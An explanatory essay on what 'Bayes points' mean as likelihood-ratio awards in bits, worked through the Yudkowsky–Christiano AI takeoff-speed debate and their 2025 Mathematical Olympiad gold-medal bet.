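# Bayes points and likelihood ratios in the AI takeoff debate

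## The takeoff dispute and what people mean by a Bayes point

A Bayes point is an informal unit of credit for anticipating an event better than a rival did. People use the phrase when discussing artificial intelligence on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI risk, and in the overlapping effective altruism movement. When an AI program beats a Go champion or wins a medal in mathematics, for example, someone may say that one side of an old argument has earned some Bayes points. The name comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. If the name is taken literally, calculating a Bayes point requires two probabilities, which the people awarding the points often do not have.

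Many of these awards concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The opposing views are associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI.

### Two views of takeoff

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff will probably be slow. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the economy and the balance of military power, so the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker systems have already changed radically. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano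 still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky expects the decisive jump to come from a world that looks fairly ordinary. In the transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says his main expectation is that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 ...". He grants that every powerful system has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. Similarly, chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

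The chimpanzee is the hardest case for Christiano. He answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a great deal of unused ability. AI companies, he argues, do select for usefulness and will make easy improvements as they go. Yudkowsky replies that the human case is still evidence about the design space, because a modest change to a brain opened up many new domains at once, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

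Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output to make the disagreement testable. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly seven times today's rate, so such a takeoff is slow only relative to a faster one. Much of what Christiano counts as slow would be moderate in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older scheme. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, cites that scheme from *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

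*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI and human output are equal, at one unit each, and takes the total from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output and the total was barely above one unit. With a little ordinary human growth added, the economy more than doubled over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet in the same four years AI output went from about 1% of human output to matching it. If AI output instead quadruples each year, the economy grows by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast. In this toy model, the line between slow and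 fast takeoff is at about a threefold increase in AI output per year.

Tom Davidson, who built a quantitative model of the gradual scenario, considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer because the scenario is still fast. He expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a later Astral Codex Ten essay, compares his scenario to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only a little higher or lower than the next. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" describe the difference between the camps better.

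The definition also combines what AI can do with how widely the economy adopts it. Yudkowsky expects regulators to keep self-driving cars off the road long after the technology works, and he points out that designing a vaccine already takes only a day, while approval takes most of the remaining time. Some LessWrong commenters expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition because they think superintelligence is near, which leaves weaker systems too little time on the market to double economic output. A takeoff could therefore count as "fast" even if AI abilities improved fairly smoothly.

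A worse problem for anyone keeping score is that if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to see the dispute settled. He is willing to argue that no four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. That gives the two men a clear proposition to disagree about, but anyone who wants to learn which view is better while it still matters has to look at smaller, earlier events and ask how much each one favors one view over the other.

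### Priors, likelihoods and bits

That question has a standard answer, which an example can illustrate. Suppose you wonder whether your neighbor has gone away for the weekend. Before looking out of the window, you think there is a one in four chance that she has. This is your prior, the probability you give a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Then you look and see that her car is missing.

When she goes away she nearly always drives, so the chance of an empty driveway, if she is away, is 80%. When she stays at home she is sometimes out on an errand at that hour, so the chance of an empty driveway, if she is staying, is 20%. These two numbers are likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence on the assumption that a hypothesis is true, written P(E|H). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, here 80/20 = 4. Bayes' theorem in its handiest form is then one multiplication:

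posterior odds = prior odds × P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)

Your prior odds that she was away were 1 to 3. The missing car multiplies them by 4, which makes 4 to 3, or a probability of about 57%. This is the posterior, your probability after the evidence. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so each doubling of the odds counts as one bit and the missing car counts as two bits. People use the logarithm because it lets them add bits instead of multiplying ratios.

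*Lesson plan*, an outline for a class on Bayes' theorem, describes the two ingredients of a posterior as how well you predicted the data and what you believed before. *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* (2023), a draft textbook, makes prediction central to the subject, with accounts of the world gaining or losing plausibility depending on how well they predicted the data. Both descriptions fit the idea of a Bayes point, which is supposed to reward prediction.

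People with very different starting beliefs can agree on the size of an award, as long as they agree on the two likelihoods. A friend who thought there was only a 1% chance that your neighbor was away would end at about 4% after seeing the same empty driveway, far from your 57%, but the evidence would multiply the odds by 4 for both of you. The likelihoods need not be high. An event that one hypothesis made 0.4% likely and the other 0.1% likely also has a ratio of 4, even though both sides would find it very surprising.

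A view can earn several Bayes points and still be improbable. People easily confuse the likelihood ratio ("this view predicted the event better") with the posterior ("this view is probably right"). *Lesson plan* cites a standard question about a cancer test for which the correct answer is 8%. Only about a fifth of doctors get it right, and their most common answer is 95%. The usual mistake is neglecting the prior. A test result can be strong evidence for a disease that the patient still probably does not have.

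### "Collect Bayes points"

In late 2021, as transcripts of their private conversations were appearing online, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in LessWrong comments about how to tell whose view was doing better. Christiano had offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology of Yudkowsky's choosing. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky had been saying that believers in gradual progress were surprised by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Christiano said that AlphaGo had not surprised him much and that GPT-3 was far closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Neither had written down the relevant probabilities beforehand, and Christiano didn't want each of them to decide in hindsight again, five years later, that the evidence had favored his own view.

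Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano write up his view of the next five years. He hoped to disagree with some of it, but even if he didn't, Christiano could still be right and "collect Bayes points for the Next Five Years". Yudkowsky compared this to publishing his own opinions on macroeconomics, which seemed obvious to him but contradicted popular takes on Twitter. He could collect the points later even if nobody had argued with him. By this standard, Dario Amodei, already known for his work on large language models, deserved some credit because he had said in advance that just making such models bigger would keep working.

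Christiano wanted something narrower: five questions on which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance of something crazy happening in some area and Christiano gave 5%. If none of the five crazy things happened, Christiano would get a Bayes point. These numbers fit the literal meaning of the term well, since five non-events would favor him by a little more than a factor of two. He thought a list of his own forecasts would not do, because if he published twenty predictions of unusual events and two came true, he did not see how that would help him decide whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky.

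Christiano is plainly right about the arithmetic. One person's forecast supplies only the numerator of a likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky's proposal implicitly uses the audience's opinion as the denominator, which is why his macroeconomics example mentions the popular takes he would contradict. A forecaster who beats conventional opinion deserves real credit, and a written forecast can later be compared with any other. But a forecast from Christiano is little help in comparing him with Yudkowsky unless Yudkowsky writes one down too.

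Yudkowsky had reasons for finding this hard. He described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as one in which smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. Both would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines on graphs where they had them. Christiano was willing to forecast revenue, investment and benchmark scores, whereas Yudkowsky cared about new abilities that suddenly appear, and thought one could usually find a smooth curve underneath them afterwards. He said he did not expect to find many questions on which he stood at 75% and Christiano at 25%. He thought they were producing something closer to images of the future, which someone could later use to try to judge who had sounded right.

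Christiano did not accept that the views agreed about the near term. He listed places where he expected Yudkowsky to forecast worse, including how often measurable trends break, whether AI profits come from areas that were already profitable, and how large a lead DeepMind had over other laboratories. He added that if the two of them really did make the same predictions for five years, Yudkowsky could not claim afterward that the world looked the way he had said it would. They eventually each gave a probability on one question, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

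Others in the same discussion used the phrase more loosely. One commenter gave OpenAI Bayes points for realizing that scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its performance, were important. The commenter gave no probability and named no rival, but was praising OpenAI for an insight it had acted on before most others did.

### What else the phrase can mean

People who use the term "Bayes points" disagree about what it means. When Quinn, a LessWrong user, asked for a link that would explain it to people outside the community, people replied with several incompatible explanations. One person advised against using the term with outsiders and suggested "points for making a correct prediction" instead.

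The commenter who gave the most exact answer took the phrase literally. If the evidence was twice as probable under hypothesis A as under hypothesis B, the odds of A against B double, which adds one bit that can be counted as a point for A. By analogy, Alice gets a point if she gave the event twice the probability that Bob did. The commenter added that this is no longer just an analogy when Alice and Bob each subscribe to a fixed hypothesis about how the world works, because scoring the person is then the same as scoring the hypothesis.

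That proviso matters a good deal in the takeoff debate, because people change their minds and hold several theories at once. Christiano, for example, puts a third of his probability on a fast takeoff, so his forecast of next year's benchmarks blends what he would expect under each view. It also reflects many opinions about computer chips and research budgets that have nothing to do with takeoff. A point for Christiano is therefore good evidence about whose next benchmark forecast to trust, but weaker evidence about takeoff itself.

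Another commenter had understood a Bayes point as credit for predicting something ahead of time, which makes the predictor more credible in future. Someone replied that "credibility" or "predictive accuracy" would then be a clearer name. A likelihood ratio can capture this meaning if both the early prediction and the view it is compared with include a probability, or are worded definitely enough to infer one. The formula doesn't reward earliness itself, but early predictions tend to score higher because other people usually still give the event a low probability. Someone who gave 50% to an event when everyone else gave it 5% has a ratio of ten, while the same 50% a week before the event, when others have reached 45%, gives a ratio of only about 1.1.

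A forecaster's misses have to count too, because someone who predicts a breakthrough every year will eventually be right. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that he had come off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their earlier debate about AI, and he named Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as others who had made bold and correct predictions. One reader objected that such claims leave too much freedom in choosing and interpreting the events, and wrote, "Log score or it didn't happen". A log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it penalizes confident misses as well as rewarding confident hits. Another commenter replied, fairly, that people who refuse to count Yudkowsky's informal successes as a track record should not circulate lists of his informal failures as one.

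Another reply to Quinn defined a Bayes point as credit for showing a truth-seeking character, rather than for predicting something. The example was a person who devised a new theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and then wrote a long post about how deeply flawed the theory was. One can still write down a likelihood ratio, because honest inquirers publish such posts more often than vain ones do, but its hypotheses concern the author's character. The ratio bears on whether takeoff will be fast only through the extra trust that readers may place in the author's later arguments.

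The term was used most broadly in an argument over Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. A defender wrote that he surely deserved "a bajillion Bayes points" for founding the community and for being decades ahead of others on the danger from AI. When pressed on what this meant, the defender explained that anyone who keeps making good long-term decisions must be doing some implicit forecasting correctly, because later events determine how good those decisions were. The critic disagreed, pointing out that Elon Musk has succeeded on a scale few people can match but is famous for poor predictions of when his own projects will be finished. A third commenter added that success may lead to more success whatever its original cause.

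The defender's idea has some merit, because success is some evidence of foresight, and repeated success is better evidence than a single success that could be luck. But to turn it into points, one would have to estimate how probable the whole career was for a good forecaster and for a mediocre one with the same energy and audience. Nobody in the argument tried, and Musk's case suggests that the two probabilities may be close.

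## How to compute an award from two probabilities

The rule that evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio takes only a few lines to derive. Write Bayes' theorem once for each of two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2:

P(H1|E) = P(H1) × P(E|H1) / P(E)

P(H2|E) = P(H2) × P(E|H2) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over every hypothesis that might be true. Nobody in the takeoff debate could say what it is, since that would mean listing all the ways AI might develop. But it is the same number in both lines, so it cancels when you divide the first line by the second:

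P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)

The posterior odds are on the left, and the prior odds and the likelihood ratio are on the right. An event can therefore favor one view over another even if both are wrong and the truth is something nobody has thought of. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log2(posterior odds) = log2(prior odds) + log2 P(E|H1) − log2 P(E|H2)

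The last two terms are the award in bits. Each logarithm is one side's log score, so the award is the difference between the two scores. If one side gave an event 40% and the other gave it 10%, their log scores are −1.32 and −3.32, and the first side earns two bits.

### Weight of evidence

This quantity is much older than the phrase "Bayes point". In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good used the example of a jury to argue that the strength of the evidence against a defendant depends only on the probability of that evidence if he is guilty and its probability if he is innocent. From this he showed that the weight must depend on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the weights of separate pieces of evidence are also to add up, the measure has to be the logarithm of the ratio.

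One of Good's examples is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so every six adds one bit in favor of loading. A roll other than six has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, a ratio of 4/5, so it subtracts about a third of a bit. These subtractions are necessary because someone who counted only the sixes would eventually conclude that every die was loaded.

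Good had learned to think this way as Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, when both were breaking German codes. Good (1979) recalled in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that the codebreakers entered weights of evidence on tens of thousands of sheets printed in the town of Banbury. Turing therefore called a factor of ten a "ban" and a tenth of a ban a "deciban". One bit is about three decibans. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest weight of evidence people could detect by intuition.

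One bit, a likelihood ratio of 2, is a small award by statisticians' standards. *bayesstats ic*, a manual page for the statistics program Stata, reproduces a scale that Harold Jeffreys, a pioneer of Bayesian testing, proposed in 1961. On that scale, a ratio below 3.2 deserves only a "bare mention", a ratio from 3.2 to 10 is substantial evidence, and a ratio from 10 to 100 is strong evidence.

### The log score

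Yudkowsky, in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, arrived at the same logarithm by asking how to score a single forecaster. He imagined a light that flashes red, green or blue each time someone presses a button. Suppose you give 60% to green on the first press and, having seen green, 25% to blue on the second. Together, these forecasts give 15% to the sequence "green, then blue". Yudkowsky required that your total score be the same whether the experimenter scores the two forecasts separately or the sequence as one forecast. The logarithm meets this requirement because it turns products into sums. In bits, the two forecasts score −0.74 and −2, which add up to −2.74, the base-2 logarithm of 15%.

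The log score also rewards honesty. Suppose red comes up 60% of the time and your score is the probability you gave to the winning color. You would do best by claiming to be certain of red, because any probability you put on another color adds less to your average score. With the log score, if you claim certainty, you lose infinitely many points the first time another color appears, and your best strategy is to say 60%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

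You can learn little about whether a theory is good from its log score alone. If you flip a fair coin twenty times, the exact sequence you see has a probability of about one in a million under the hypothesis that the coin is fair, for a log score of −20 bits. Yudkowsky wrote that such tiny probabilities are fine "so long as no other theory does better", so you compare theories by subtracting one's log score from the other's.

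The forecasting site Metaculus uses this subtraction to score forecasters. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, its Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. With only two forecasters, the Peer score is the award in different units. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance. On a yes-or-no question, an 80% forecast earns 68 points if the answer is yes and loses 132 if it is no. Those scores are 100 times the award in bits against a rival who said 50%.

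A forecaster can get a better log score than someone who is better calibrated. Forecasters are calibrated if things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Yudkowsky compared two people answering ten yes-or-no questions. The first knows nothing, says 50% every time, and is perfectly calibrated. The second says 90% every time and is wrong twice, so she is overconfident. But she gave the full set of correct answers a probability of 0.9^8 × 0.1^2, or about 1 in 232, while the first person gave it 1 in 1,024. Her log score is about two bits higher because she knew something about the answers.

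### Why one probability is not enough

A camp's award depends on its rival's probability as well as its own. If both camps gave an event 90% and it happens, the ratio is 1 and the award is zero. If one camp gave it 90% and the rival gave it 95%, the first camp loses about 0.08 bits, despite having been confident and right.

A camp that gave an event only a 10% chance earns one bit if the event happens and its rival gave it 5%. If the event does not happen, the camp loses just 0.08 bits, since it gave the non-event 90% and its rival gave it 95%. Asking "did your view predict this?" is therefore a poor way to award Bayes points.

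People can sometimes judge the ratio of two probabilities without knowing either one. I. J. Good thought that jurors would find the ratio easier to judge directly, because the probability of any detailed body of evidence is tiny, often less than 1 in 10^100, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Likewise, someone might be confident that an AI breakthrough was about twice as probable on one view as on the other without being able to put a number on either probability. The ratio is enough to compute the award if the breakthrough happens, but computing the award if it doesn't happen requires the actual probabilities. If they were 2% and 1%, a non-event would earn the side with the lower probability about 0.015 bits, but if they were 90% and 45%, it would earn that side about 2.5 bits.

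### Christiano's two examples

Christiano's proposed batch had five questions, with him at 5% on each crazy event and Yudkowsky at 20%. If nothing crazy happens on a question, Christiano had given that outcome 95% and Yudkowsky had given it 80%, a ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If the questions are independent, five such results in a row give

(0.95 / 0.80)^5 ≈ 2.4

or about 1.24 bits. What Christiano called a Bayes point is thus slightly more than one bit.

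You can check this from the chance that none of the five crazy events happens, which is 77% under Christiano's probabilities and 33% under Yudkowsky's. Dividing 77 by 33 again gives about 2.4. Yudkowsky could therefore lose this point quite easily even if his probabilities were exactly right. If exactly one of the five events happened, he would gain a factor of 4 from it and lose a combined factor of about 2 on the other four, ending up about one bit ahead.

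Later in the discussion, Christiano gave a less dramatic example: eight bets on events that he gives a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives 12%. He said that he would gain a factor of 2 if none of the events happened, and that Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 if one did. The first figure is right, since (0.96/0.88)^8 is 2.01. The second is slightly low. The one event gives Yudkowsky a factor of 3, and the seven non-events divide it by (0.96/0.88)^7, or 1.84, which leaves 1.63. Christiano may have divided 3 by his factor of 2, which counts eight non-events instead of seven.

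| Events that happen, out of eight | Chance if 4% is right | Chance if 12% is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for the 4% forecaster |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for the 12% forecaster |
| Two | 3.5% | 19% | 5.3 for the 12% forecaster |
| Three | 0.3% | 5% | 17 for the 12% forecaster |

Each event that happens gives the higher forecaster 1.58 bits, while each one that doesn't gives the lower forecaster only 0.13. In Turing's units, these awards are nearly 5 decibans and less than 0.4. If Good was right about what human intuition can detect, people will notice every event that happens and hardly any that don't, even though the awards for those that don't add up to a factor of 2. People who judge by general impression will therefore tend to favor whichever side expects more surprises. Writing the forecasts down and adding up the awards avoids this bias.

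### How many questions it takes

Before agreeing to a set of bets, two forecasters can calculate how much they should expect to learn from each one. Suppose one forecaster gives an event probability q, the other gives it probability p, and q is correct. The event happens a fraction q of the time and then earns the first forecaster log2(q/p) bits. The rest of the time it earns her log2((1 − q)/(1 − p)) bits, which is negative if q is the higher number. On average she earns

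expected bits = q × log2(q/p) + (1 − q) × log2((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If one forecaster says 12% and another says 4%, the higher forecaster gains about 0.08 bits per question on average if 12% is right. If 4% is right, the lower forecaster gains about 0.06 bits per question, found by swapping the two numbers in the formula.

According to Good, Turing pointed out to him in 1941 that the expected weight of evidence in favor of the truth is never negative. It is zero only when each possible outcome has the same probability under both hypotheses. Turing used this expected weight to estimate how useful one of his codebreaking methods would be. Forecasters can use it the same way to choose questions.

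Suppose they want to reach odds of 10 to 1, Jeffreys's threshold for strong evidence. That takes 3.32 bits, or about 42 independent questions at 0.08 bits per question and about 58 at 0.06. The following table gives the same calculation for other disagreements.

| The two forecasts | Expected bits if the higher is right | Expected bits if the lower is right | Questions needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
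| 75% and 25% | 0.79 | 0.79 | about 4 |
| 20% and 5% | 0.20 | 0.14 | about 16 or 25 |
| 12% and 4% | 0.08 | 0.06 | about 42 or 58 |
| 2% and 1% | 0.006 | 0.005 | about 590 or 740 |

Four questions at 75% against 25% would provide as much evidence as several dozen at 12% against 4%, but Yudkowsky did not expect to find many questions of the first kind. Questions about very improbable events are nearly useless, even when one forecast is double the other, because the event almost never happens and its absence barely favors either forecast. Christiano put one event at about 1% and told Yudkowsky that if Yudkowsky's figure was only 2%, they should probably talk about something less extreme.

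These numbers of questions are averages, and actual results can easily differ by chance. If 12% is right, 42 questions should produce about five events, which would give odds of nearly 10 to 1 in favor of the forecaster who said 12%. But there is about a 24% chance that three or fewer happen. Three events would leave the two forecasters almost level, and fewer would put the wrong one ahead. Good warned that the spread is much larger than one might guess. In one case he worked out, the evidence should favor the truth by a factor of 40 on average (averaged in decibans), but there is a one-in-six chance that the factor is less than 2.5.

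Averaging the bits shows a loss that averaging the ratios does not. Turing noticed that the average likelihood ratio in favor of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. If 4% is right, for example, the 12% forecaster gets a factor of 3 on 4% of questions and 0.917 on the other 96%, and these average to 1. But the factors multiply from one question to the next, so his rare gains do not make up for his frequent small losses, and over a long run he almost certainly falls behind.

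### What a valid award requires

An award means what people want it to mean only if both camps assign probabilities to the same event, described in the same way, and base them on the same background information. The probabilities must also follow from the worldviews themselves, not from their holders' other beliefs.

An award can depend heavily on how the event is described. Yudkowsky imagined two theories about the price of a bag of walnuts, which turns out to end in 51 cents. One theory had given 90% to exactly 51, and the other had spread 90% evenly over the ten numbers in the fifties. Both gave 90% to a prediction that came true, but the second gave 51 itself only 9%, so the first wins by 10 to 1. If the event is described as "a price in the fifties", the two theories are practically tied. The finer description uses more of the evidence, and it is the better choice as long as both sides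 have an opinion about the details.

To make an award, the two sides must first forecast the same measure, but in the takeoff debate they often had opinions about different details. Yudkowsky said he would not be especially surprised if machine translation suddenly spread to new domains, but he doubted that this would cause a visible jump in profits. Christiano forecast the economic value of machine translation, which he expected to grow each year by closer to a factor of two than a factor of ten. If translation software suddenly became much better while its revenue grew steadily, both could say they had expected it.

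"Wouldn't be especially surprised" is also not a probability, as Christiano complained. It could mean 10% or 40%, and against a rival who said 5%, the first gives an award of one bit and the second gives three. Both sides should write their numbers down before the event and keep a record of all their forecasts. Yudkowsky said that if someone had correctly predicted the exact sequence of twenty coin flips in a sealed envelope, he would begin to suspect the coin, provided that she had sealed only one envelope and not a million.

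Background information matters because forecasts improve as the event approaches. Suppose one camp gives an event 10% in January, and its rival gives it 40% in December, after a successful prototype. If the event happens, the rival earns two bits, even if the first camp would also have said 40% after seeing the prototype. In that case, the two bits reward the rival for forecasting later. Metaculus deals with this by averaging each forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, so a forecast counts for as long as it stands.

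A rival's opinion is also information. Yudkowsky said that hearing a very low number from Christiano had probably moved him somewhat toward it, but that they should compare the estimates they had reached before taking each other's views into account. He was right, at least for testing the two worldviews. If each man moves halfway toward the other before the contest begins, their forecasts may both become more accurate, but the result will be weaker evidence of whose original view was better. Metaculus hides the community's forecast at the start of many tournament questions for a related reason, to stop people from copying it.

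The hardest requirement to meet is that the numbers follow from the worldview. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), a standard review, explains that to compare the predictions of two scientific theories, Jeffreys used a statistical model to give the probability of the data under each. Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly relied on their own judgment instead of a model.

Christiano gives a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, so his forecasts blend the two views, and this can shrink an award. Suppose an event has a 3% chance on the slow view and a 12% chance on the fast view. Someone who puts two thirds of his belief in the slow view and one third in the fast view should forecast 6%. If the event happens, a rival who is certain of the fast view will have given it twice the probability he did, which earns the rival one Bayes point. But the event is four times as likely on the fast view as on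 the slow view, so comparing the views directly would give two points.

A worldview is a bundle of more specific theories. One version of the fast view might predict frequent, visible leaps in AI abilities before the end, and another might predict almost nothing unusual until it is too late. If the first gives some leap a 30% chance and the second gives it 10%, the fast view gives it 20% when the two versions are equally probable, but only 15% when the second is three times as probable as the first. With a rival view at 5%, that change in weights reduces the award from 2 bits to about 1.6. Good noted that Turing's group sometimes had to take weighted averages like this during the war. Kass and Raftery recommend checking how much a conclusion depends on such assumptions, which for a takeoff award would mean calculating it with several plausible sets of weights.

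A forecast may also have nothing to do with takeoff. Christiano claimed that his view of advanced AI came from the same beliefs and models as his near-term forecasts, so better near-term forecasts should count in its favor. He suspected Yudkowsky would reply that Christiano might well forecast such things better, but that this was irrelevant to how the most powerful AI would arrive. If Yudkowsky's view does leave those near-term questions open, answering them better earns Christiano credit as a forecaster but no bits for slow takeoff. But then Yudkowsky cannot count past surprises of the same kind as evidence for fast takeoff either.

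## A bet with both probabilities stated: AI and the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano each gave a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry or number theory. Each problem is worth seven points, and about 8% of contestants win gold. AI researchers had set the IMO Grand Challenge, which is to build a machine that wins gold under the same time limits.

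### How the numbers moved

The disagreement came up in the November 2021 comment thread where Christiano was looking for something to bet on. Yudkowsky suspected that he was more optimistic than Christiano about computers proving theorems. He thought the field might lack one key trick, as Go programs had once lacked a way to combine neural networks with tree search. He said he would not be surprised at all if shocking headlines in 2023 led to an AI meeting the challenge in 2024.

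Christiano's first reaction was that the challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away". He put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1%, then perhaps 2% on reflection, and the chance of a win by the end of 2025 at under 4%. Then he looked at some recent exams. A gold medal usually requires solving five of the six problems, but he found that four had been enough more often than he remembered from competing in 2008. Some problems, including much of geometry, are also far easier for software than for people, because a program can solve them by brute force. And an AI would have four exams, from 2022 to 2025, so it might get lucky on one. For these reasons, he raised his estimate for a win by the end of 2025 to 8%.

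Yudkowsky arrived at his number faster. When another commenter mentioned that Metaculus gave about an 8% chance of the challenge being met by 2025, he said his own probability was at least 16%, and that he would have to look into it before saying how much more. In February 2022, Christiano set out both forecasts in a LessWrong post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and offered Yudkowsky a last chance to revise. "At least 16%" is hard to score. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of 2 in credit if an AI won gold. If so, Christiano thought, Yudkowsky should name a higher number in advance, so that Christiano would gain more if no AI did. Yudkowsky didn't name one, and after emailing him, Christiano decided to treat the forecast as exactly 16%.

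With both probabilities fixed, anyone could calculate the award in advance. Yudkowsky would earn log2(16/8), or 1 bit, if an AI won gold, and Christiano would earn log2(0.92/0.84), or 0.13 bits, if none did. Christiano rounded his award to an eighth of a bit. If Christiano had stayed at 4%, Yudkowsky would have stood to earn 2 bits and Christiano 0.19.

Yudkowsky's possible award therefore fell by half because Christiano looked at old exam papers. Christiano later wrote that the change was "not really about AI forecasting", since he had changed his number within a week without seeing any progress in AI. He thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He also blamed selection, because Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which the two disagreed most. If you search many questions for the largest gap between two people, you will tend to find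 one that somebody has misjudged, so the gap will exaggerate how far apart their views are.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

Yudkowsky nearly won the bet a year early. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the company's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. They also exceeded the time limit, taking minutes to solve one problem but up to three days for the others. Christiano had said in advance that a silver or bronze medal would earn Yudkowsky no credit. He put the chance of such a result at maybe 20%, and Yudkowsky had given no figure to compare with it.

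The near miss made the exact wording of the bet important. Yudkowsky's forecast was for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", and he had suggested that someone might show it on past problems that the AI had not trained on. Christiano's was for an AI built before one of the four contests being able to win gold in it. Traders followed the bet on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, in a market called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Some argued that the market should count a new OpenAI model if it did well enough on the 2024 exam in early 2025. Christiano answered that he would consider only the 2025 exam and count only an AI built before it.

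In a longer comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a looser version, in which an AI could attempt the 2025 exam until the end of the year. If Yudkowsky's 16% belongs to that version, the fair comparison is 16% against 10%, and the award for gold is 0.68 bits. Yudkowsky's probability for the stricter version should have been a little lower. If the stricter rules lowered it by a fifth, as they did Christiano's, it would have been about 13%, and 13% against 8% gives about 0.7 bits. The full bit would then come from comparing Yudkowsky's probability for the looser version with Christiano's for the stricter one. But Yudkowsky said "at least", so his true probability may have been high enough to make up the difference.

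The wording did not affect who won the bet. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems under the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access. According to the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, three former medalists graded each proof and agreed on a total of 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google model had earned the same score, graded by the contest's own officials.

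Christiano had written detailed conditions shortly before the exam. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and could earn no partial credit. A company could not change its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He was willing to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. These conditions cover several concerns that mathematician Terence Tao raised after the announcements. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) cites his point that results can change dramatically if a team gets more time, submits only the best of several students' answers, or quietly withdraws after failing. The IMO's graders confirmed Google's solutions but did not check how the system had produced them, so the public still has to trust the companies on some of these points. Quiet withdrawals matter less here, because the bet depended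 only on whether any AI succeeded.

A later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* notes that the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

### The hardest problem

Christiano was more confident about a second claim, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem on any of the four exams. He thought hard combinatorics problems, which tend to call for a new idea instead of a standard method, were especially difficult for machines. To avoid choosing the hardest problem in hindsight, he defined it in advance as number 6, or as number 3 if number 6 is geometry or if number 6 is algebra and number 3 is combinatorics.

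In 2024, problem 6 was a functional equation, which counts as algebra, and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 3. DeepMind's systems failed to solve it or problem 5, the other combinatorics problem that year. They did solve problem 6, though perhaps not within the time limit. Google DeepMind called problem 6 the hardest in the competition because only five human contestants had solved it. Christiano had written that he would prefer to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam. If he had done that by counting human solutions, he would have picked problem 6.

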